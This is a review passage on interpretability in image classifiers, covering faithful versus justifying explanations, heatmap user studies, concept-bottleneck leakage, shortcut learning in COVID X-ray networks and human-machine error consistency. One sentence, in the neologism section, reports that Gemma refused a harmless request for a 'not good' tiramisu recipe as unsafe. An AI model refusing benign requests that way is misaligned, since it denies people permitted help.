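| CLIP | images with captions | 79.7 | 0.44 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | images with captions | 71.4 | 0.44 | 3.38 |

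People understood the features of all four foundation models less well than those of ViT-B, the classifier of the same size, even though the foundation models were more accurate on ImageNet. The study concludes that capability and interpretability are unrelated, but six models are too few to establish that. The correlations between interpretability and accuracy were moderately negative (−0.48 to −0.60), though they could be due to chance. But the results count against the idea that better models naturally become easier to understand.

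Models whose similarities matched people's odd-one-out choices on THINGS tended to have more understandable features, with correlations of about 0.85. Agreement with people on the broad comparisons in the Levels dataset showed the same trend less clearly, and agreement on fine visual similarities had no reliable relationship with how understandable the features were. A model that places foxes nearer to cats than to teapots may therefore be more likely to have features that people recognise, even if it is no better at judging which of two cats looks more like a third.

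The strongest relationship was with how concentrated a feature's activity was. People more easily understood features active in a small part of the photograph, such as an ear, than features active across the whole scene. The study tested more than two dozen correlations on the same six models, so it can't separate the effects of concentration and human-like similarities, and one or two of the weaker correlations could be due to chance.

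Whether a network relied on the same regions of a photograph as people do was not clearly related to how understandable its features were. This fits the earlier concern that human importance maps show where a network is sensitive but not which features it uses there.

People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had understood a feature. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, even though these scored lowest on both clicking and agreement between descriptions.

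## What an explanation of a classifier can truthfully say

A faithful explanation of a classifier's answer describes what produced that answer, whether or not people find the explanation convincing. If a classifier called an animal a cat because of the texture of its fur, a faithful explanation would mention the fur. "It has whiskers and pointed ears" would be a good reason to call the animal a cat, but it would not explain the classifier's answer.

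### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Freiesleben and König define an explanation of a decision as the actual reasons for it, and a justification as good reasons for it. If the classifier relied on whiskers to answer "cat", then "it has whiskers" is both. But the fur, whiskers and claws on the DARPA slide would justify that answer whatever features the network had used.

A justification can still help someone check a particular answer, since they can look for the whiskers without knowing anything about the network. But someone who wants to know whether the classifier will recognise a cat from behind needs the actual reasons for its answers. Freiesleben and König argue that a method of explanation should start from a specific purpose, because different purposes call for different explanations. For example, if an automated system rejects someone partly because of their age, telling them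 they would have succeeded if they were younger is useless as advice but may give them strong grounds for contesting the decision.

They also warn that researchers fit explanations to human intuition. A paper might show a heatmap, an image that marks the regions that most influenced the answer, and point out that it highlights the cat's face. Readers then tend to trust both the method and the classifier. But if the classifier relies on the sofa, a researcher who tries ten methods and keeps the one that highlights the face has thrown away the accurate heatmaps.

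Freiesleben and König accept that people, too, often justify their decisions without knowing their real reasons, but they see no reason to set the same low standard for machines. That seems right, especially since researchers can run a network again on an altered photograph and see whether its answer changes, which is much harder to do with a person.

### Reasons learned from descriptions of birds

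Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, built a system that explains its classifications in ordinary English. It might call a bird a western grebe because the bird "has a long white neck, pointy yellow beak, and a red eye".

The system's classifier recognises 200 species of North American birds with 84% accuracy. A second network then writes a sentence based on the classifier's internal representation of a photograph and the species it predicted.

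1. It learned to predict, word by word, what people had written about the photographs. The collection had five human descriptions for each of 11,788 images.
2. It earned a reward for sentences that identified the species. A separate program read each sentence, without the photograph, and the reward was the probability it gave to the right species.

Neither part rewards the network for mentioning what the classifier used. If the classifier recognised grebes by the water around them, the sentence could still include the red eye, because people who describe grebes mention it. The explanation is therefore a prediction of what people would say, and those people had only described the birds, without giving reasons for classifying them.

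Changing the predicted species can change the sentence the system generates. For the same photograph, it generated a sentence about a brown wing and a white breast when given the label "cliff swallow", and one about a red belly and a blue head when given "painted bunting". Hendricks and colleagues report that the "painted bunting" label made the system include colours that were not in the picture.

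They also asked two experienced bird watchers to rank sentences from five versions of the system for 91 photographs, with 1 as the best rank. The full system had an average rank of 2.78. A version that received only the name of the species, and so wrote the same sentence for every bird of that species, averaged 2.92. A version that received the photograph but not the species averaged 3.11. With two judges, these gaps could easily be noise, but the experts evidently ranked sentences written without the photograph nearly as well as the full system's.

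Hendricks and colleagues call their model a justification system and contrast it with an "introspection" system, which would report how the model reached its answer, for example by naming a highly active filter. They chose justification because it may be more useful to people who don't know how computer vision works. *Context-aware Captions from Context-agnostic Supervision* (2017), a later paper on image captions, describes the output more bluntly as "post-hoc rationalizations".

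### Altering the photograph

*Explaining in Style* (2021) describes StylEx, a method from Google that searches for the reasons behind a classifier's decisions by changing photographs and recording how the classifier's output changes.

1. Researchers train an image generator to reproduce photographs from lists of numbers. The reproduction has to look like the original, and the classifier has to give it nearly the same probabilities.
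2. They change one number at a time, which might open the animal's mouth or widen its pupils, and measure how far the classifier's output moves.
3. They keep the number with the largest average effect, set aside the photographs on which it had a large effect, and repeat the search on the rest.

The method finds changes without instructions to look for ears or pupils, and people name the changes afterwards by looking at the altered pictures. In *Introducing StylEx*, Lang and Mosseri (2022) report that for a classifier of cats and dogs the changes included folded ears, slit-like pupils and open mouths. After seeing two animations of one change, people picked out another animation of the same change 93% of the time, compared with 65% for changes found by an earlier method.

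The change in the classifier's output when the picture changed is much better evidence than a plausible sentence, but it does not show that ears and pupils are most of what the classifier uses. When the researchers changed up to ten attributes in each of 1,000 photographs, the answer flipped between cat and dog in only 25% of them. They needed 40 attributes to flip 94%. Changing up to ten was enough to flip the answer for 91% of photographs with a classifier of healthy and sick leaves, and for all of them with a classifier of eye disease. The researchers attribute the low figure for cats and dogs to the large visual differences between them.

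The altered picture may also differ from the original in ways people can't see. Training rewarded the generator for reproducing whatever the classifier responds to, which could include the faint, brittle patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found. If the generator also changed such a pattern when it widened the pupils, people would attribute the whole effect to the pupils when they caused only part of it. One test is to retouch the pupils by hand and check whether the classifier's output changes as much.

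Lang and Mosseri point out that even a correct result concerns "a classifier, not reality". If the classifier associates open mouths with dogs, this might be because people tend to photograph dogs when the dogs are panting.

### Whether heatmaps help people predict a model

If an explanation teaches someone how a model works, that person should become better at predicting its answers. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) tested heatmaps this way with 1,150 people. In each of three sessions, participants studied five photographs with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Some saw heatmaps while they studied, but nobody saw them during the test, because a heatmap could give away the answer without teaching anyone how the model works. A control group saw maps of what generally stands out in a picture, unrelated to the model.

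The participants predicted the outputs of three models. One told huskies from wolves by the background. Another sorted leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. The third was a ResNet-50 that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. For the huskies and the foxes, the model had misclassified half of the examples shown, so people couldn't do well just by recognising the animal. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three sessions, for three of the six kinds of heatmap.

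| What people studied | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 62 | 75 | 60 |
| Answers and unrelated maps | 59 | 77 | 56 |
| Saliency | 66 | 85 | 60 |
| SmoothGrad | 74 | 85 | 56 |
| Grad-CAM | 82 | 83 | 54 |

Heatmaps helped a great deal with the huskies and somewhat with the leaves, but none of the six kinds helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that knowing the location is not always enough. People can work out the rule from a map that highlights snow, but a map that highlights the ears of both kinds of fox doesn't show them which property of the ears matters. The maps were also less useful when the highlighted regions of the two categories looked more alike, which supports this explanation.

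The study also compared usefulness with a standard measure of faithfulness, which is how far the model's score falls after deleting the pixels that a map marks as most important. Maps that did well on this measure were no more useful to people, and if anything slightly less. An explanation still has to be accurate, but it also has to be simple enough to use. A complete list of a network's weights, for example, would be perfectly faithful but would help nobody.

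People's ratings of an explanation are not a good guide to whether it helps them predict a model's answers. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five explanation methods on models that classify text and tables. Participants predicted the model's answers both for new inputs and for altered versions of inputs they had seen. They gave some of the highest quality ratings to a method that combined several kinds of explanation, but it did not clearly improve their predictions. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) summarises other studies with similar results, including one in which heatmaps did not help people predict a model's answers to questions about pictures.

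Such studies are slow and expensive, so *ConSim* (2025) replaces the participants with a language model, which is given the explanations and then predicts another model's answers. This makes it practical to compare many methods. But an explanation that helps a language model might not help a person, so the best methods would still need to be tested with people.

### The choice of concepts and examples

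An explanation made of named concepts, such as "whiskers", gives more than a location, but the names depend on the images that researchers use to find them. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023) applied network dissection to the same network with two different collections of labelled photographs. Of the 123 neurons that matched a concept in both, 69 got very different names. One neuron was named "bathtub" using one collection and "cat" using the other. Only 7 of the 69 responded strongly to both concepts, so neurons that respond to several concepts account for little of the disagreement.

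The researchers also tested how many concepts people can handle. They asked 125 people to mark which concepts appeared in a photograph and then work out the model's answer, using either an explanation with 8, 16 or 32 concepts or ten example images. They halved the number of photographs for the 32-concept group because the full set was "too long and overwhelming". Adding concepts can make an explanation more accurate, but eventually people can no longer use it. Researchers who want a simple account of a cat classifier may therefore have to leave out much of what it does.

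### Measuring agreement with human explanations

Checking heatmaps one at a time is tedious, so *Explanation Alignment* (Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, 2024) averages the agreement between people and a model over a whole dataset. One measure of agreement is intersection over union, the measure from network dissection, here between the region the heatmap highlights and the region people consider relevant. The other is whether the heatmap's most important pixel lies inside the region people consider relevant.

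Bang and colleagues tested the measures on handwritten digits with a small coloured square in the corner. They trained one network on images where the colour always matched the digit, so it could learn to ignore the digit. They trained another with random colours. Both networks scored at least 98% on test images where colour and digit matched. But the most important pixel was on the digit in 70% of images for the network trained with random colours and in 5% for the other. So the researchers could use the measure to find the shortcut without suspecting the square in advance. With random colours, the accuracy of the network that relied on colour fell to 46%.

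Even the better network's most important pixel was off the digit in 30% of images, although the coloured square could not help it. Some of this is probably noise in the heatmaps, but some may reflect a sensible strategy, since the empty space on the left of a 3 distinguishes it from an 8. The "human explanation" was only the outline of the digit, so it left out such gaps.

For ImageNet, the human explanation is a box around the object, so the measure can show that a classifier relies on the sofa, but not whether it uses whiskers or fur texture.

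A more serious mistake is to use agreement with people to judge the heatmap method instead of the model. As Colin and colleagues point out, this assumes that the classifier uses the same features as people. If it doesn't, a method that wrongly highlights the features people use will score higher than an accurate one.

### Classifiers that have to use named concepts

Designers can build a classifier whose reasons are visible, instead of trying to explain a finished one. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a score for each concept on a fixed list, such as whiskers, pointed ears and slit pupils. It then predicts the category from those scores alone. In principle, "cat, because of the whiskers and ears" is then a faithful explanation, since nothing else could have affected the answer. A user who sees that the model has missed the whiskers can also correct that score and get a new answer.

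The weakness is that a concept score can carry more information than its name suggests. Suppose that half of the cat photographs and half of the dog photographs show whiskers, so that whether whiskers are visible doesn't help to tell the animals apart. A network might still produce these scores:

| Photograph | Correct whisker label | Whisker score |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, whiskers visible | 1 | 0.97 |
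| Dog, whiskers visible | 1 | 0.93 |
| Cat, whiskers hidden | 0 | 0.07 |
| Dog, whiskers hidden | 0 | 0.03 |

The scores predict whiskers almost perfectly. But the next step can learn to treat scores of 0.97 and 0.07 as "cat", and scores of 0.93 and 0.03 as "dog". The network may have got that difference from the texture of the fur. If so, an explanation that credits the whiskers would be false, even though the model seems to have passed everything through its named concepts.

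Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the category as

I(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > I(*C*; *Y*)

Here *C* is the correct concept label, *Ĉ* is the model's score for the concept, *Y* is the category, and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity tells us about another. If cats and dogs are equally common in the example, the correct whisker label gives 0 bits of information about the animal, while the score gives 1 bit, which is enough to identify it. Scores can also leak information about other concepts. For example, the whisker score might partly encode ear shape.

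Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. A user who changes the whisker score from 0.93 to 1 means that the whiskers are certainly there. But the change also erases the hidden signal for "dog", so the answer may switch to "cat" for a reason unrelated to whiskers.

Rounding each score to 0 or 1 removes the leak in this example. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that do this, called hard concept bottleneck models. A network could still pass extra information through systematic errors, such as labeling some dogs that have whiskers "no whiskers", though this would lower its accuracy on the concepts.

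Rounding can also make the classifier less accurate. Three yes-or-no concepts have only eight combinations, so a model that uses nothing else can't separate more than eight categories. It also loses every reliable cue that isn't on the list, including cues people have no name for. A longer list helps, but people have to label each concept, and a network may find the concepts harder to learn than the categories. "Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations" reports that on a standard bird dataset, a network learned the species much better, on average, than 112 concepts describing them. How much accuracy a bottleneck loses therefore depends on how well the chosen concepts cover the task.

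Concept embedding models are designed to reduce this drawback by giving each concept a list of numbers instead of one score, but this also allows more leakage. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, using automatically discovered concepts and one training run each. Leakage about the category was 0.05 for the ordinary design, 0.10 for concept embeddings and 0.11 for a design that treats concepts as probability distributions. A low leakage score doesn't guarantee that the concepts explain the answer. The fourth design, ECBM, scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the category from the image and not from its concepts.

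A model with hundreds of named concepts may be accurate even if the names are wrong, because a long list of meaningless concepts can preserve all the information in a network's internal numbers. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves a version of this for concepts that are random weighted sums of those numbers. If a simple classifier can separate the categories using the original *d* numbers, it can very probably still do so using a number of random sums proportional to *d*. For example, anyone who knows both 2*a* − *b* and *a* + 2*b* can work out *a* and *b*, whatever the sums are called.

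The paper's remedy is to split the decision into a series of smaller ones, such as animal or object and then cat or dog, each with its own few concepts. With *m* such decisions, it would take about *m* times as many random concepts to keep every decision possible. This makes leakage harder but doesn't rule it out.

Some designers add an open bypass, which carries information from the image to the answer without going through the concepts. The concepts then explain the answer incompletely, but the explanation could be more truthful than one with a leak. If designers measured how much the bypass contributed, they could report that the concepts "whiskers" and "ears" accounted for part of the answer and that unnamed information from the image accounted for the rest.

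### New words for a model's concepts

If a classifier uses a feature that has no name, people could give it one. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that researchers should coin words for machine concepts. Its premise is that people and machines have different concepts, and that even those they seem to share will turn out to differ. Calling a neuron a "sentiment neuron" encourages people to assume that it tracks what they mean by sentiment. A new word would remind them that they still have to find out what it tracks.

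Hewitt and colleagues concede that a long description in ordinary words might be enough, but reply that nobody would want to talk about houses without the word "house", or could easily form "houseboat" without it. To the objection that machines will come to share human concepts as they improve, they reply that systems that outperform people are likely to move further from those concepts. The comparisons of similarity judgements give this reply some support, since better classifiers did not reliably judge the similarity of images more as people do.

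They tried the idea on Gemma, a language model. They added a word to its vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers that represents the word, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. To capture what Gemma rates as a good answer, they had it write several answers to each question and score them, then trained the word on the contrast between the highest-scored and lowest-scored answers. Asking for an extremely "good" answer in this new sense produced answers that Gemma rated 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 3.2 for an extremely "not good" one. When asked for a "not good" tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused, saying it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. So what Gemma rates as a bad answer seems to include refusals, which few people would have guessed from the word "bad".

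In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked models to describe their new words in ordinary English. A description could sound plausible and still be wrong, so they tested it by putting it in a prompt in place of the word and checking whether the model behaved the same way. Some of the descriptions that passed contained what they call "machine-only synonyms", words that people see as unrelated but that have a similar effect on the model, so a description can pass the test without helping people understand the new word.

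### Teaching grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero

Chess can be used to test whether people can learn a machine's concepts without words. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became stronger than any human player by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many human chess concepts can be detected in its network, although it never saw a human game. A newer chess network seems to depart from human concepts in its deeper layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found that concepts such as control of the centre could be detected with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in its deeper ones.

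In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players lack.

1. They took positions where AlphaZero had considered several lines of play, and looked for a direction in its internal space that was higher along the line it chose than along the worse ones.
2. They kept a direction only if examples of it helped a weaker version of the network to play similar positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates.
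3. They removed another 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's own games did not represent them better than human games did.

They then gave four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, puzzles based on the surviving concepts. The grandmasters first solved some puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

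| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score on the puzzles rose from 25% to 47% after they studied the concepts. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated it to the same square. The weakness made a queen sacrifice possible a few moves later. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before and two of four afterwards.

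There was no control group, so the grandmasters may have learned only to look for stranger moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think players at this level already look for unusual ideas. They also say their descriptions of the concepts may not fully capture them. But the design has an advantage over any explanation in words, because it directly tests whether people can predict what the machine will do. The leaf experiment ran a similar test for image classification, using beginners instead of grandmasters.

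People can learn a pattern from examples only if they can perceive it. Examples might teach them to see a regularity in cat fur that they hadn't noticed, but no number of examples would teach them to see a pattern that changes each pixel's brightness by half a percent. Software could measure such a pattern and report it under a new name, but people would have to trust the measurement.

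## What classifiers say about inputs unlike the labelled data

A faithful explanation is useful partly because it can help predict how a classifier will handle unlabelled inputs. Test accuracy is already a good guide when those inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled data, but the labels may not determine how the classifier handles other inputs.

### Two rules that fit every label

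In the sofa shortcut example, the collection has 500 photographs of cats, all taken indoors, and 500 of dogs, all taken outdoors. A classifier can label every photograph correctly by looking for a cat's face or by looking for a wall or a sofa, so the two rules have the same loss and the same accuracy on a test set from the same collection. They give different answers only on photographs unlike those in the collection, such as one of a cat in a meadow.

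Which rule the network learns therefore depends on other things, such as its architecture and its random starting weights. Even a few exceptions in the data may not determine which rule it learns. If 5 of the cats were in gardens, the indoor rule would still be right 99.5% of the time, and a large network could memorise the 5 exceptions.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many classifiers that do equally well on held-out data. They distinguish this from a conflict between scoring well on the labelled data and working properly elsewhere. Suppose some of the photographs are so dark that the sofa is visible but the animal isn't. A classifier that uses the sofa will then score higher than one that doesn't, so training rewards the shortcut. In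 a real case, a skin cancer classifier relied on ink marks that surgeons had drawn around lesions doctors judged cancerous. The marks were useful evidence in the training images because they recorded the doctors' opinion, but a new patient's skin would not have them.

The two problems have different symptoms. If a shortcut improves accuracy on the training data, every network trained on that data should tend to learn it, but if several rules fit the data equally well, networks trained in the same way should behave differently on new kinds of input.

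### Fifty networks that differ only by chance

D'Amour and colleagues looked for such differences by training 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other chance elements of training. They also trained 30 versions of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images. They tested both groups on altered ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The spread in the table is the standard deviation between networks, in percentage points.

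| Test images | ResNet-50 accuracy | Spread | BiT accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Contrast altered | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Brightness altered | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

The ResNet-50s differed from one another more than 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. A network's ordinary test score barely predicted how well it would do on the altered images, so a developer could not have used it to pick the best network. BiT was much more accurate on every test, but its copies also differed from one another.

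The random seed explains only why some of the 50 copies of ResNet-50 did worse than others on pixelated photographs. All 50 did badly, so the seed does not explain why accuracy fell so far.

Pairs of equally good ResNet-50s assigned different labels to 16% of ImageNet photographs and 51% of ObjectNet photographs, so the label for about half of the ObjectNet photographs depended on which network was trained. Part of the increase is because ObjectNet is harder, and two networks that are both wrong can assign different wrong labels.

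D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies differed more on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the copies were nearly the same in how well their confidence matched their accuracy on all four familiar camera types, but quite different on the new one. Ten copies of a skin classifier also varied more within some skin types than overall, although for most types this could be due to small samples.

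### Chest X-rays from two sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. Many were trained on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* to find out what the networks had learned.

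Their first dataset combined 408 positive X-rays, collected in a public repository from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of lettering on the images, therefore predicted the label perfectly. For a second dataset, they took both positive and negative X-rays from the region around Valencia, Spain, expecting this to leave fewer shortcuts.

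Networks trained on either dataset ranked a random positive X-ray above a random negative one more than 99% of the time on new X-rays from the same dataset, but only 70% to 76% of the time on X-rays from the other. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing. The drop occurred even for networks trained on the Spanish dataset, which was supposed to be safer.

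The drop in performance remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. This is evidence against the explanation that the networks had learned real signs of disease that were less visible in the Spanish dataset. Many of the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests of patients whose lungs may have looked normal, while an X-ray in a scientific paper probably shows the disease clearly. Simpler networks did no better.

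Heatmaps showed that the networks responded to the lungs but also to the edges of the image and to the marker that identifies the left or right side of the body. The researchers tested the marker's effect by swapping the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50% for the negative patient. For the positive patient, it fell only from over 99.9% to about 99%, so the marker was not the only evidence the network used. Swapping random patches of the same size almost always had a smaller effect.

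Testing a network on X-rays from another hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues studied networks trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In both of their datasets, the patient's position in the image differed between positive and negative X-rays, so a network could use it in either. They conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of the disease.

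The harm to patients was probably small. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of such networks was likely rare or nonexistent, since doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. But a review a year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically usable models. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes shortcuts as a major reason for this, and notes that adding more data does not necessarily help. Better data may help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the label in a popular open dataset but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals, though those three could still contain other shortcuts.

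### The husky and the snow

A classifier that uses snow to tell wolves from huskies is probably the best-known example of a shortcut. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) states, "We trained this bad classifier intentionally", although people often cite it as an accident of ordinary training. The researchers picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

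The experiment tested whether people would notice that the classifier was relying on the background. The researchers showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had all taken a course in machine learning. The classifier had got two of the photographs wrong, a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. At first, ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned the background as something it might be using. After they saw which parts of each photograph had influenced the answer, three trusted it and 25 mentioned the background. The experiment gives no evidence about how often networks learn such shortcuts.

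A text example in the same paper is better evidence of what happens by accident. The researchers trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, using a standard collection of online discussions. It was right on 94.0% of held-out messages but only 57.3% of websites about the same two subjects, where guessing would give 50%. The messages had headers and authors' names that revealed the category. A second version, trained with many of these clues removed, was right on 88.6% of the messages and 69.0% of the websites, so choosing between the two by their accuracy on held-out messages would have meant picking the one that did worse on the websites.

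### Measuring whether two observers make the same mistakes

These cases show that classifiers can depart from people on unfamiliar inputs. To measure how far they do, researchers give people and networks the same unusual pictures. Comparing accuracy is not enough, because a person and a network could both be right 80% of the time and fail on completely different pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency for this purpose. It counts two observers as agreeing on a picture if both are right or both are wrong, and corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

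error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two observers are each right on 80 of 100 pictures and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the pictures and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they will agree on 68% by chance. If they agree on 84% instead, the score is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, and 12 of each observer's 20 mistakes are on the same pictures, compared with 4 by chance. A score of 0 means their mistakes overlap no more than chance, and a score of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures.

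The measure doesn't distinguish between different wrong answers, so if a person mistakes a cat for a dog and the network calls the same cat a teapot, they count as agreeing. A high score also doesn't prove that two observers work in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two computer programs can sort a list by different methods and always produce the same result. A low score is more informative, since observers who used the same method should tend to fail on the same pictures.

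The highest possible score also depends on accuracy. If a person is right 80% of the time and a network 95%, they must disagree on at least 15% of the pictures. Chance agreement is 77%, so the score can't exceed (0.85 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77), or about 0.35. A network that is always right scores 0 with everyone, so a network can become less human by this measure just by becoming more accurate than people.

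Geirhos and colleagues first applied the measure to 16 standard convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, using silhouettes, line drawings, and the pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture. People's errors overlapped with one another well beyond chance, and the networks' errors overlapped with one another even more. But on the line drawings and the mixed pictures, the overlap between people and networks was close to zero. A network designed to resemble the primate visual system matched people's errors no better than an ordinary ResNet-50 did.

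*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) turned this into a larger benchmark. It has 17 sets of pictures, including blurred, noisy and low-contrast photographs as well as sketches and silhouettes. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories.

### Blurring and generative classifiers

For a while, models trained to generate images seemed to classify them more like people than other models did. Such a model can classify a picture by testing which category's caption fits it best. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reported that Imagen, an image generator from Google, had an error consistency of 0.31 with people on the benchmark and a shape bias of 99%, higher than people's. Learning to generate images may have led the model to process them more as people do, which would have supported theories that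 human vision works in a similar way.

Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, noticed a simpler difference. Imagen shrinks every picture from 224 pixels across to 64 before classifying it, which removes fine detail. Without retraining a version of CLIP, which does not generate images, they tried shrinking the pictures it was given and also tried blurring them. The table gives the results, with people's agreement with one another in the first row.

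| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| CLIP, normal pictures | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| CLIP, shrunk pictures | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| CLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |

Blurring alone took CLIP past Imagen, and it had a similar effect on almost all the other models Wolff and colleagues tested. This badly weakens the case that generative training made Imagen more human, but does not quite refute it, because they did not test Imagen on full-size pictures.

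Their explanation is that the eye and the first stages of visual processing also remove fine detail, especially when a picture appears only briefly. When they filtered the pictures using published measurements of what people can see in 200 milliseconds, CLIP scored 0.365, almost the same as the 0.37 it scored with the best blur. They chose that blur using the benchmark's own pictures, so 0.37 may be slightly too high. The filter behind the 0.365 score was not fitted to the benchmark, because the published measurements came from separate experiments decades earlier.

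Blurring also lowered CLIP's accuracy to exactly the human level, which raised the highest score it could reach, but that can't fully explain the score it got. Mistakes added at random would have made CLIP's errors match people's less closely, so the new mistakes must have been mostly on pictures that people also found hard.

The result shows that a measure of human likeness can depend heavily on the test conditions. The blurred model resembles people who get a fifth of a second to look. With more time, people would make fewer mistakes, and Wolff and colleagues expect a larger share of those to be random slips, which no model could predict.

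### Silhouettes and the newest models tested

In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) compared 45 models, ranging from image classifiers to general-purpose chatbots, with people on 80 black silhouettes of everyday objects. The human answers came from ten people in an earlier experiment. Thirty-four models classified the silhouettes more accurately than the average person, but only four (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-Pro) matched the average error consistency between two people, which was 0.49. The table shows some of the results. Its last column is the share of silhouettes for which a model gave the most common human answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

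| Observer | Accuracy | Error consistency with people | Most common human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 71.9% | 0.49 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.59 | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 85.1% | 0.49 | 86.5% |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.45 | 73.8% |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.37 | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.32 | 71.3% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 76.2% | 0.22 | 66.2% |

A model's accuracy did not reliably predict whether it made the same mistakes as people. SigLIP was more accurate than CLIP but shared fewer of people's errors. Newer models were not reliably more human-like either. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 scored 0.33 and 0.39, well below Opus 4.6. In *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness*, Kubota and Fukiage (2025) similarly found that the most accurate of 69 models at judging distances in photographs were not the most human-like.

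With only 80 silhouettes, the exact number of models that match people is uncertain. GPT-5.4-Pro passed the threshold by 0.004, and a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash missed it by 0.007. Claude Opus 4.6's high score does not mean that it is more humanlike than people are. Athreya and Malladi compared each model with the average of ten people. When they scored each person against the other nine in the same way, the highest score was 0.62.

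A model that makes the same errors as people on silhouettes may still judge objects differently from people in other tasks. Athreya and Malladi also gave the models odd-one-out trials with photographs from THINGS. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the most common human answer 40.4% of the time, compared with the 39% it would have scored by always choosing the same position.

### Ordering the tests by human difficulty

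Averages over many kinds of distorted picture can hide large differences. People may recognise nearly everything when the blur is slight and nothing when it destroys the image. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, therefore arranged 65 conditions from the 2021 benchmark by how hard they were for people.

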